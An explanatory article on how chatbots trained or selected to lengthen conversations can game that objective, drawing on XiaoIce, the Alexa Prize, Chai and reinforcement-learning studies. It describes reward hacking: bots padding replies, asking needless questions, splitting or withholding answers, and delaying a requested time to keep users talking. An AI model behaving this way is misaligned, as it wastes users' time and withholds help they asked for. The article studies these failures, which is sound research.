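# How dialogue systems game session-length objectives

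## What session length measures

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. Some dialogue systems perform tasks, such as booking a table. Others, which their developers call social chatbots, exist for the sake of conversation. Developers of social chatbots have often judged their work by how long people keep talking, and some have trained or selected their systems to make conversations longer. A long conversation can mean that the user is enjoying it, but it can also mean that the system padded its answers, asked unnecessary questions, or was slow to get to the point.

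Session length can be the same whether a user enjoys a conversation or struggles through it. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a ghost story, likes it, and steers the plot through twelve exchanges. Another asks which documents a visa application needs, but the system keeps mistaking this for a question about renewing a passport. The user rewords the question eleven times before getting the right answer, so this session also lasts twelve exchanges.

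### Counting turns and closing sessions

A turn is one user message and the system's response. A session is a series of turns that ends when the user leaves or stays silent for a set time. Session length is the number of turns in a session, although some developers count minutes instead. Mean conversation length is the average number of user messages per session. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used this measure at the chatbot company Chai in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*.

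Session length is easy to confuse with dwell time and retention. Dwell time is the number of minutes a user spends on a response, a page or a session. Retention is the share of users who come back after a given number of days. Someone who exchanges three messages with a chatbot every morning counts as retained, even though each session is short.

Counting turns is simple, but deciding when a session has ended is harder. A voice assistant can ask people to say "stop", but on a screen, most people just leave. *Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (2022) gives the example of a customer who leaves a browser window open without logging out, so the log has a start time for the visit but no end time. Developers therefore set a timeout, and the software closes the session after that many minutes of inactivity.

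Web analytics tools usually end a session after 30 minutes of inactivity. The help page Google's *[GA4] Session* gives this as the default for Google Analytics, though site owners can extend it to almost eight hours. According to *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014), earlier researchers took an average gap between logged actions and added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which later users rounded up to 30. The 2014 study examined a large collection of datasets and argued for one hour instead. *What's in a Session* (2010) found no natural break in web browsing data at which to cut, so the choice of timeout was arbitrary and largely determined the resulting session statistics.

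The disagreement matters when comparing session lengths. Suppose the reader of the ghost story stops after six turns, eats dinner for forty minutes, and comes back for the other six. A one-hour timeout yields one session of twelve turns, while a thirty-minute timeout yields two sessions of six, halving the average length for the same conversation.

Chatbot platforms add their own rules for when a session ends. In Microsoft's *see how many billed sessions your bot consumes*, a session closes when the user ends it, when 30 minutes pass without a new message, when it lasts more than an hour, or when it exceeds 100 turns. Microsoft's *analytics overview* gives a 36-minute timeout for a conversation, which may contain several sessions. Microsoft's pages also differ on when an unfinished session counts as abandoned. *Analyze conversational agents* gives a 30-minute timeout, while *Analytics considerations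 for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel* gives 60 minutes from the start of the session. Under the 60-minute scheme, a user who sees the closing survey and leaves without answering counts as "resolved", even if they left in frustration.

### Why designers adopted length

Session length is attractive mainly because it requires no extra data collection. Every conversation leaves a log, even if the user gives no feedback. Ratings are much scarcer and also noisy. *Athena 2.0* (2021), a paper on an entry in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, found that only about 20% of users gave one. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri et al., 2018) reported a standard deviation of 1.5 on the competition's five-point scale, and noted that one user may give five stars for humour where another finds the same bot ignorant.

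The alternatives to session length had problems too. Researchers had borrowed automatic scores from machine translation, which count how many words a response shares with a reference answer. This makes little sense for small talk, where hundreds of replies may be equally good, and the scores matched human judgement poorly. Paying people to compare responses works better, but Irvine and colleagues point out that annotators must rank tens of thousands of responses for each system and may struggle to say which of two is more engaging. Retention is closer to what a company wants, but a thirty-day figure takes at least thirty days to collect, while session length is available within hours. Each group of users also has to stay with the same chatbot for the whole period.

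Besides being convenient, session length had a reasonable argument in its favor. People can stop talking to a chatbot whenever they like, so if they carry on, they presumably find it worth their time. This argument is strongest for the ghost story and weak for the visa question, where the user carries on because the system has not yet helped.

### Social chatbots: longer is better

The best-known measure of session length is conversation-turns per session (CPS), which comes from work on XiaoIce, a social chatbot Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) defined CPS as the average number of turns in a session and made it the success metric for social chatbots. They expected one turn for a web search, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a system that completes tasks, and ten or more for a social chatbot.

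By that standard XiaoIce did very well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported an average of 5 turns per session for the first version and 23 for the fourth, which appeared in August 2016. The average was still 23 two years later. In their user study, conversations between humans averaged 9. The developers also used the metric to decide what to build. In a month-long test, adding a component that changes the subject when the user seems bored raised the average for ordinary chat by half a turn.

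Zhou and colleagues on the XiaoIce team acknowledged that session length can mislead, because a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation. They therefore averaged over millions of users and periods of one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a bot that always talks like this. They also accepted that skills which finish a task quickly shorten sessions at first, but may earn the user's trust.

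However, averaging session length over the long run helps less than it seems to. People who give up on a chatbot stop contributing sessions, so the average can go up if bored users leave and devoted ones stay. This is why the team's second metric, the number of active users, matters. When the developers tested a module for recognising users' emotions, session length did not change significantly, but active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Even together, the two metrics cannot distinguish a user who returns contented from one who returns compulsively, and Zhou and colleagues warned that users might become addicted. They had found a text conversation of 7,151 turns that lasted more than 29 hours, and they capped sessions at 30 minutes to protect users' health.

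Amazon used duration more publicly in its Alexa Prize, announced in September 2016, which challenged university teams to build "socialbots" that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes. According to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), a user said "Alexa, let's chat", reached a randomly chosen socialbot, and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked the user to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again.

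The socialbots fell far short of twenty minutes. By the end of the first semifinals, the median conversation across all 15 lasted 1 minute 35 seconds. The 2017 winner, Sounding Board, averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the finals, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), but with recruited participants rather than members of the public. *Athena 2.0* notes that many users entered the competition by accident and left after a turn or two, so very short sessions did not always reflect the bot's quality.

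The Alexa Prize never judged systems on duration alone. It chose two of its first three finalists on ratings alone, and by 2021 the grand prize required an average rating of 4.0 as well as 20 minutes of conversation. The competition is therefore a useful check on whether longer conversations are also more enjoyable.

Socialbots that held people longer also tended to get higher ratings. Venkatesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, between a bot's median conversation duration and its user ratings. Because this result compares whole bots, it does not show that any particular long conversation was a good one. The same researchers trained a model to predict the ratings of individual conversations from their duration, number of turns, wording and response times. On about 60,000 conversations, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real ratings.

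Venkatesh and colleagues also considered a case much like the visa example, in which a socialbot that fails to understand may collect extra turns as the user tries to clarify. They concluded from a random sample of conversations that the effect was negligible, but as a precaution they recruited more than 2,000 users to rate conversations specifically for engagement. Their conclusion may well have been right for those socialbots. The average conversation in their data happened to be twelve turns long, and they could not have identified from the turn count which conversations resembled the ghost story.

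### Task-oriented systems: shorter is better

Developers of systems that book tickets or answer questions have traditionally wanted shorter sessions. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey of the field, lists turns per session as something to minimise in question answering and task completion, but to maximise in social chat. For a task-oriented system, it suggests a large reward at the end if the task succeeds and a small penalty for every turn.

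*A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) has a typical formula. A dialogue earns 20 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, minus one point for each turn, with a limit of 25 turns. Applied to the visa question, this gives nearly the reverse of what a social chatbot's metric would give:

| What happens | Session length | Task reward |
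|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the first turn | 1 | 19 |
| Right answer on the twelfth turn | 12 | 8 |
| No answer after twelve turns | 12 | −12 |
| System gives up after one turn | 1 | −1 |

The turn penalty works here because a separate test checks whether the system did its job, which prevents a system from scoring well merely by being brief. Social chat has no such test, so length became a proxy for success.

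Per-turn penalties can favour abandoning a difficult request over completing it. Under the benchmark's formula, an answer that arrives on turn 22 scores −2, which is worse than giving up immediately. The penalties also assume that "shorter dialogue is better," as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) puts it. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* and found no established basis for believing that shorter dialogues give users a better experience. They thought the opposite could be true, since some problems need a longer conversation.

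Even so, *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) still rewards whole dialogues for success and efficiency, and it adds a second reward at each turn for responses that improve the user's mood.

### From a measurement to a target

Using session length to shape a system's future behavior is riskier than using it to compare finished systems. Explaining why requires a few terms from machine learning.

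A system's policy is its rule for choosing a response. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The system responds, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that choices leading to higher rewards become more likely. If the reward is session length, training strengthens whatever tends to keep the session going.

Waiting for real users to react is slow, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a response would earn. They can use it in reinforcement learning, or leave the chatbot's model unchanged and use a simpler method called best-of-N. The chatbot drafts N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the reward model gives higher scores for longer sessions, best-of-N filters out drafts that are likely to end the session.

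In all these cases session length is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they care about. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. The Alexa Prize correlation could well weaken in this way, because it came from socialbots whose teams wanted high ratings as well as long conversations. A system that pursues duration alone may find ways of prolonging a chat that those teams had no reason to try, and the correlation of 0.81 doesn't show how users would rate them.

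Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its stated reward but fails at its purpose. It does not require an intention to deceive. If long sessions earn reward, training can reinforce misunderstandings that lead a user to reword a question eleven times, just as it reinforces good storytelling.

Session length is gameable, meaning that a system can raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. It can be hard to tell when this has happened. In an early example described by Shum and colleagues, a user asks XiaoIce for the time. XiaoIce has the answer but replies with something else, gives the time only at the end of the exchange, and then asks whether the user is planning a trip. The developers present this as a way to understand the user better and move to a more interesting topic. The user may have enjoyed the longer exchange, but the turn count would have risen even if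 they hadn't.

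## How session length becomes a training signal

A log records how many turns a session lasted, but a chatbot chooses its responses one at a time, so developers who train on session length first have to convert it into a score for each response. They can then train a reward model to predict those scores, or use the scores to change the chatbot's policy directly. Alternatively, they can have the chatbot talk to a simulated user and reward responses that keep that user from leaving, which requires no logged scores during training.

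### Dividing a session among its responses

Suppose a user leaves a session after the sixth response. The third response may have been delightful and the fifth so dull that the user lost interest, but a turn count of six doesn't show how each response affected the user's decision to stay or leave. Researchers call the problem of dividing an outcome among the steps that led to it credit assignment.

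Irvine and colleagues worked at Chai, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. They assumed that the last few responses in a session had failed to interest the user and that all earlier ones had succeeded. A response gets the label 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise, so the last K responses in every session get 0. (The paper's printed index ranges put one response in both groups, but the text beside them makes the intended rule clear.) With K = 1, the label records only whether the user replied, much like Pang and colleagues' "replied" label and the event that Meta's p(continue) model predicts.

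Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, based each response's reward on the session's length and the response's position in it. In a session of N responses, response n earns γ^(N−n) × N, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The final response earns more in a longer session, and responses further from the end earn progressively less. The paper prints the formula for responses before the last one, and extending it to the last gives a reward of N.

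Here are both rules applied to the six-response session, with K = 2 and γ = 0.9:

| Response | User messages still to come | Label, Irvine and colleagues | Reward, Jaques and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.86 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.40 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

Chai's rule gives the last response 0 because the user left after it, while the other formula gives it the most because it came at the end of a long conversation. The discount also has a large effect. At 0.5, the value Jaques and colleagues list for their experiments, the first response would get only 0.19.

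Under Chai's rule, the sixth response counts as a failure even if it was a complete answer and the user left contented. In the visa example, the system misunderstood the question eleven times before getting it right. With K = 2, the first ten wrong answers get a 1, while the eleventh wrong answer and the right one both get a 0. If the system had answered correctly on the first turn, its only response would also have got a 0.

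The formula from Jaques and colleagues gives a correct answer 12 on the twelfth turn but only 1 on the first. Even the first misunderstanding in the twelve-turn session receives 3.77, more than an immediate correct answer.

Some labelling errors cancel out over millions of conversations. For example, people who leave to catch a bus do so after good and bad responses alike, which adds noise without favouring either. Errors from people who leave satisfied don't cancel out, because they follow complete answers more often than incomplete ones. The harm depends on what people use the chatbot for, and is probably smaller in role-playing apps, where few people go for practical information.

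More recently, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaced the fixed formula with a language model that reads the transcript and divides a single session-level score among the turns. The researchers then train a smaller reward model on these turn-level scores and use it for reinforcement learning. Human evaluators rated the resulting conversations notably better than those from earlier ways of dividing the score. A language model that reads the visa transcript could in principle detect that ten of the rewarded answers were wrong. But if the session score is the session's length, the model still divides twelve turns' worth of credit for a conversation that should have taken one turn.

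### Selecting responses at Chai

Irvine and colleagues had a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, each cut off after one of the chatbot's responses. A full conversation therefore produced one partial conversation for each response in it. The records also included how many messages the user sent afterward, whether the user pressed a button to regenerate the response, and any star rating.

The researchers trained reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, to predict a response's label from the response and the conversation before it. The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, a much larger model with six billion parameters. They had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversational data made it bland.

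The researchers used best-of-N, usually with N = 4, instead of retraining the chatbot on the labels. In live A/B tests, they randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. Most tests tracked conversations for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 sessions. Retention tests followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

The abstract reports that mean conversation length rose by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. The results section gives smaller increases in length. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the conversation would continue raised mean length by 50.9%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points. Setting K to 2 worked better than setting it to 1, but the paper gives the size of the gain only as a placeholder, "X%". Larger values of K brought no further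 benefit.

The most informative test compared three labels over the same thirty days. One reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the response without regenerating it, and the last whether both would happen. The figures are changes relative to the chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Regenerated responses | Retention at day 30 |
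|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training on continuation alone produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Training to predict whether users would regenerate a response barely lengthened conversations but doubled that gain. The combined label had the best retention but lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, far less than the headline 70%, so the headline figures for length and retention come from different tests.

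Even so, this is the strongest evidence that length can track something users want. The continuation label did not directly measure enjoyment, yet selecting for it increased retention by 12.1% (±4.4 points), and users regenerated fewer responses. Both results would be surprising if the reward model had mainly been selecting irritating filler. Mean conversation length also fell when the researchers deliberately slowed the chatbot, by about 3% for a one-second delay and 6% for two seconds.

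The optimisation was mild, however. Best-of-4 can only choose among responses the chatbot was already likely to write, which limits its ability to find new ways to keep users. Irvine and colleagues described it as a first step towards reinforcement learning. Increasing N from 4 to 16 lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but they didn't report retention at that setting.

The researchers also did not ask users whether the longer conversations had been worth the time, or examine whether the selected responses contained more questions, teasers or padding. Star ratings might have helped, but the researchers used them only as another training label, and 84.3% of ratings were already the maximum four stars.

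The average also leaves out the longest conversations. On 25 October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations lasted ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% went past 500 and 0.1% past 5,000. So many extreme values made the average unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. That is a reasonable statistical fix, but it removes the conversations where compulsive use would be easiest to see. It also means that a conversation stretched from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the average.

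Chai's free plan also affected the data because it limited users to 70 messages a day. Conversation lengths spike at 70 because some users sent all their messages in one conversation. If those users didn't return to it, the labelling rule would treat the last responses before the cut-off as failures, even though the users may have wanted to continue.

### Training on length and other implicit rewards

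Jaques and colleagues went further than Chai by changing the chatbot's policy. They put more than 40 dialogue models online, collected conversations with them, and used offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed set of past conversations. They based rewards on implicit signals from users while chatting, such as laughter or cheerful messages, rather than explicit ratings.

The danger with offline training is that the system can overestimate how well an unfamiliar response would work and never get to test it on anyone. To limit this, the researchers penalised the policy for drifting away from the language model it started as. In simplified form, training maximised

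reward / c − D(new policy, original model),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c sets how much drift a given reward can buy.

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning made the bot much worse. One of the rewards gave a response half a point for containing a question word and another half for a question mark. The bot asked a question every turn and filled every response to the maximum length, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" Paid raters scored each bot from one to seven on five qualities, for a maximum of 35. The bot trained without the penalty averaged 8.7, compared with 16.0 for the model before reinforcement learning.

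That bot exploited the reward for questions, which it could collect whatever the user did. Rewards that depend on the user's reaction, such as session length, are harder to earn. An earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), gave session length about 12% of the weight in a combined reward. It also trained eight bots, each on a single reward and with the penalty for drifting.

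The bot trained only on conversation length scored 13.6 out of 35, compared with 18.6 for the model before reinforcement learning. All eight trained bots scored below the original model, so the drop can't be blamed on length in particular. The best of them, trained on positive sentiment in the user's messages, scored 15.4. The length-trained bot finished in the middle of the group, slightly ahead of one trained on users' explicit upvotes and downvotes, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The training data contained only about 14,000 exchanges, and users had voted too rarely for the votes to be much use.

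The experiment was also a poor test of whether training on length makes people want to stay. The raters were paid workers who had to complete a minimum number of turns, and the bot trained on length didn't clearly produce longer conversations with new users.

For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues collected about 45,000 exchanges and checked each candidate reward before using it by comparing the scores it gave to upvoted and downvoted responses. Conversation length was not higher for upvoted responses, so they left it out of the combined reward. This suggests that length is a weak guide to which response deserves the credit, though it does not contradict the Alexa Prize correlation, which compared whole bots.

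Leaving out length did not solve the problem, as the better of the two bots trained on the combined reward with the drift penalty scored 12.2, below the original model's 16.0. The trained bots repeated themselves more, which the researchers thought might come from too little data. They also accepted that their rewards probably did not cover everything that makes a conversation good.

### Training on simulated sessions

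Logs also contain only the response the system gave, so they don't show how the same person would have reacted to a different one. A user simulator, a model that plays the user, lets developers try several responses at the same point in a conversation. It also lets them reward a response for what happens several turns later.

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two simulated agents talk to each other. The chatbots of the time often killed a conversation with "I don't know", or got stuck saying "See you later" to each other. To discourage this, the researchers gave each message a reward with three parts:

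reward = 0.25 × ease of answering + 0.25 × new information + 0.5 × coherence

The first part of the reward used a language model to estimate how likely a message was to draw one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and was higher when a dull reply was less likely. The second part penalised an agent for repeating its previous message, and the third favoured messages that made sense given what came before. After a simulated conversation, training made the messages in it more or less likely according to the total reward.

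Li and colleagues used conversation length to evaluate the system, not to train it. In conversations started from 1,000 opening messages, the trained model averaged 4.48 messages, counting both agents' messages, compared with 3.40 for the model it was built from and 2.68 for a standard model. Some of this improvement was bound to happen, because they considered a conversation over when an agent gave a dull reply or repeated itself, and the reward discouraged both.

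Human judges, a more independent check, preferred the trained model's conversations 72% of the time and the earlier model's 12% of the time. When they judged single responses instead, the trained model won 40% and lost 36%, which was not a significant improvement. The benefit appeared over several messages, which was the aim of training on whole conversations.

But the model also learned a habit of ending its replies with a question. Asked "How old are you?", it replied, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" In one simulation, the two agents kept asking each other's name and age. The repetition penalty compared only an agent's consecutive messages, so alternating between two questions avoided it. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward could not capture everything that matters in a conversation and that rewards from real people would be better.

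Later work has continued to train on whole sessions. *DynSess* (2026) found that this consistently beat training on individual turns for role-playing chatbots. Credit assignment remains difficult, though. *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional support dialogue, explains that giving a whole conversation one reward provides only weak guidance about individual turns. Comparing alternatives at every turn would be more precise, but it soon becomes unmanageable, since eight candidate responses at each of ten turns produce more than a billion possible conversations.

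Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, found a more efficient way to make these comparisons and used the user's willingness to stay as the reward. They trained a simulator on conversations between players of an online game and its computer-controlled characters. The simulator was trained to imitate a player's style and to begin every reply with a marker for continuing or ending the conversation.

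The reward depends on the probability that the simulated user produces the ending marker. The researchers double this probability, cap the result at 1, and subtract it from 1. If the simulated user has a 20% chance of leaving, the response earns 0.6. At 50% or above, it earns nothing. A multiplier makes the simulated user gradually less patient during training, so by step 100 the same 20% chance earns only 0.52.

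Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several responses to the same message and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Peng and colleagues drew eight responses, then simulated what might follow each one, branching two ways at every further turn. They looked about five turns ahead at the start of a conversation and only one near the end. This required roughly 950 simulated exchanges per conversation tree instead of a billion.

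A response's final score is 30% its own reward and 70% the average reward at the ends of the conversation branches that follow it. A response with an immediate reward of 0.5 and an average end-of-branch reward of 0.8 scores 0.71, while one with rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.49. Training therefore favours the first, even though the user was less pleased with it at the time.

In an example from the paper, a user who has been working overtime all week wishes the world would blow up. A chatbot trained with ordinary GRPO jokes about it, then offers to send bubble tea and claims to know the user's office address. The simulated user leaves when it turns out that the chatbot doesn't know the address. The chatbot trained on branching conversations asks what happened and eventually suggests ways to slack off at work without getting caught. Its first response had a higher risk of making the user leave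 than the GRPO chatbot's (0.22 against 0.14), but the conversation lasted longer. Here the reward did penalise a bad response, since the false claim about the address made the user leave.

The reward contains no separate term for quality. The chatbot loses as much reward when a simulated user leaves because it has solved their problem as when one leaves bored. Peng and colleagues recognised that a chatbot might prolong conversations with pointless questions or other tricks. They addressed this mainly in the prompt, which forbids meaningless phrases intended to keep the user talking but also tells the chatbot to include specific questions. A small penalty for drifting from the original model also restrains the chatbot somewhat.

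Much also depends on whether the simulator leaves when a real person would. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that ordinary AI assistants told to play a user rarely end conversations. Their F1 scores for identifying when to stop were between 3 and 15 out of 100. Peng and colleagues' simulator had the same weakness, but training it on real players raised the correlation between its conversation lengths and those of real users from −0.46 to 0.74. Training does not remove every difference, though. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that most fine-tuned simulators left 18.6% to 50.5% of their turns empty, compared with 6.9% for real users.

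Peng and colleagues checked quality separately when they evaluated the finished chatbot. In simulation, their method lengthened the average conversation by 34%, from 3.91 turns to 5.23. Five human experts then talked to each version without knowing which was which. Their conversations lengthened by only 9%, from 4.53 turns to 4.95, and their ratings for how engaging the chatbot was slipped from 2.79 to 2.77 out of 4. GPT-5 also rated conversations, and its engagingness ratings rose from 3.70 to 3.82.

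The experts gave slightly higher marks for consistency and diversity, and their reported overall average rose from 3.24 to 3.36. But that average includes conversation length as a fifth score alongside the four quality ratings. Without length, the average rises from 2.92 to 2.97.

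## Why maximising length rewards filler

Dialogue length and quality can diverge, as they did for Peng and colleagues' experts, even if nobody intends to waste the user's time. The following worked example shows how.

### Splitting one answer over several turns

Suppose a user needs six pieces of information, such as the names of the documents for a visa application. They leave once they have all six. Until then, after each response, they stay for another turn with probability p and otherwise give up.

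Let m be the number of turns over which the chatbot spreads its answer. Every session has a first turn. It reaches a second turn with probability p, a third with probability p², and turn m with probability p^(m−1). The expected session length is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + p + p² + … + p^(m−1) = (1 − p^m) / (1 − p)

(Multiplying the left-hand side by 1 − p leaves 1 − p^m.) The user gets the last piece only if the session reaches turn m, so the completion rate is p^(m−1).

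| How the chatbot answers | m | Expected turns, p = 0.9 | Completion, p = 0.9 | Expected turns, p = 0.5 | Completion, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pieces at once | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Two per turn | 3 | 2.71 | 81% | 1.75 | 25% |
| One per turn | 6 | 4.69 | 59% | 1.97 | 3% |

Suppose a user continues after each turn with probability p. Splitting a six-part answer into one part per turn makes sessions almost five times as long when users are patient (p = 0.9), but 41% of them leave without the full answer. When users are impatient (p = 0.5), splitting almost doubles session length, and only 3% get the full answer. Extending an answer from m turns to m + 1 adds p^m to the expected length, so splitting lengthens the session for any p above zero.

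If a chatbot answers fully in its first response, the session lasts one turn, which is the lowest possible score. Other methods cannot score lower, however much they annoy people, so the chatbot incurs no penalty within the session for splitting its answer.

The extra turns don't need to contain any information either. If the chatbot makes small talk for five turns and then lists all six documents, the expected length is still 4.69 turns and the completion rate is still 59%. But people who leave early now get nothing, so the average user receives 3.5 pieces instead of 4.7. Sessions are longest when the chatbot never gives the last piece. At p = 0.9 these sessions average ten turns, and nobody gets a full answer.

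The only penalty for splitting an answer is the loss of future visits. Suppose a user who gets a full answer spends V more turns with the chatbot, over all later sessions, than a user who gives up. Counting those turns, answering at once beats splitting only if V is greater than p/(1 − p). This threshold rises with users' patience, from one turn at p = 0.5 to nine at p = 0.9. Even then, the loss affects training only if the reward includes later visits, which the length of a single session does not.

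### When longer sessions do serve the user

The example assumes that all six pieces fit comfortably into one response, that users are equally patient at every turn and have nothing else to ask, and that the turns have no value apart from the information in them.

Someone following a recipe may prefer to get one step at a time, even though this makes the conversation longer. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) contrasts a student who benefits from a long chatbot conversation with an engineer who wants a quick answer. The same person can be in either position on different days, so a developer can't solve the problem just by sorting users into two groups.

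Users may also lose patience when they notice a chatbot being slow. If giving one piece per turn lowered p from 0.9 to 0.6, the expected length would be 2.38 turns, less than the 2.71 from giving two pieces per turn at the original p. Impatience can therefore limit how finely the chatbot splits its answer, but giving the full answer at once still isn't the best way to maximise length, because that session lasts only one turn.

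The example breaks down when the user wants the conversation itself. A ghost story has no sixth piece after which the reader is done, and a good twist makes them want more. To model this case, suppose that a user who has received a full answer makes a new request with probability r, and that the chatbot handles each request in the same way. Answering at once then produces longer sessions whenever r is greater than p, that is, whenever satisfied users are more likely to carry on than unsatisfied users are to wait.

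With p = 0.9 and r = 0.95, sessions average 20 turns if the system gives full answers and 10.7 if it splits them into one piece per turn. With r = 0.3, which seems closer to the visa question, full answers give 1.4 turns and split answers give 5.7. Role-playing apps may well be among the cases where full answers lead to longer sessions. That would fit Chai's finding that selecting responses to keep the conversation going also brought more users back.

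### Why users stay when they gain little

The users in the six-piece example leave at random, whereas real people decide whether to stay. The usual defence of session length is that people stay only when it's worth their time. Economists have tested this reasoning in models where users weigh every decision.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) models a perfectly rational user who wants information before making a choice. The platform controls what information the user gets and when, and aims to hold as much of the user's attention as possible. The user would rather get the same information in less time, and can leave at any moment.

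In the simplest example, the user must choose between two equally likely options. The right choice is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and each unit of time spent waiting reduces the payoff by 2. If the user could design the hint, they would choose one that is right 73% of the time after an average wait of 0.11 units, for a net gain of about 0.24. The platform can instead offer a hint that is right 92% of the time after an average wait of 0.40 units. The user's net gain falls to 0.02, but they still wait because guessing immediately would gain them nothing on average.

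The platform can keep stretching the wait until the user gains nothing, because being free to leave guarantees only that staying is no worse than leaving. Hébert and Zhong proved the much more general result that a platform that maximises engagement leaves the user no better off than if they had chosen without any information.

The result requires a platform with perfect knowledge of the user's preferences and no limits on how it presents information. When Hébert and Zhong restricted the platform's choices, users could keep some of the benefit. A chatbot that writes its own responses can vary their form widely, but it has much less information about its users than the platform in the model.

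Competition should also help. *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024) describes earlier work by Knoepfle in which several sources compete for one person's attention and reveal everything in the shortest possible time. The paper's own model has a single expert, and the best way to keep the user waiting depends on which of the two is more patient. If the user is less patient, the answer may arrive at any moment, which gives the user a reason to keep waiting. If the user is more patient, the expert reveals nothing for a while and then everything at once, much like five turns of small talk followed by the six documents.

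### Users who stay longer than they want to

People also do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host with a bowl of potato chips. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from the bowl alone whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host won't refill it.

Their model divides the user into two selves. An impulsive self takes the next item without thinking about it. A reflective self decides whether to visit in the first place and judges what the visit was worth. Kleinberg and colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but an item in a feed can stand for a turn in a conversation. The model has four variables:

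| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of an item while the reflective self is still interested |
| W | What the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere |
| q | Probability that the reflective self remains interested after an item (the content's "span") |
| h | Probability that an item makes the impulsive self take another (its "moreishness") |

The paper writes moreishness as p, but h avoids confusion with the probability of staying in the six-piece example.

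A visit has two stages. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each leaves the user better off by v − W. After that it wants to leave, but it has to wait until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This takes another h/(1 − h) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the stages together gives:

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + h/(1 − h)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − hW/(1 − h)

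The reflective self can foresee all this. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Here are some results for v = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | h | Expected items | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
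| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Two of these rows average ten items, but the user gains 10 in one and nothing in the other. A developer who sees only session lengths cannot tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the developer can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. They also pointed out the odd pattern this would produce in the data, where engagement climbs steadily as the content becomes more moreish, then drops to nothing when users quit "cold turkey". This happens even though the platform in the model wants its users to be happy, because it mistakes long sessions for evidence that they are.

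Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so moreishness isn't always harmful. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + h, with q still 0.8. Utility then peaks at about 6.5 when h is 0.55 and the average visit lasts 6.2 items. Up to that point, users benefit more as visits get longer. But visits keep getting longer until h reaches 0.90, where they average 14.5 items and users gain nothing.

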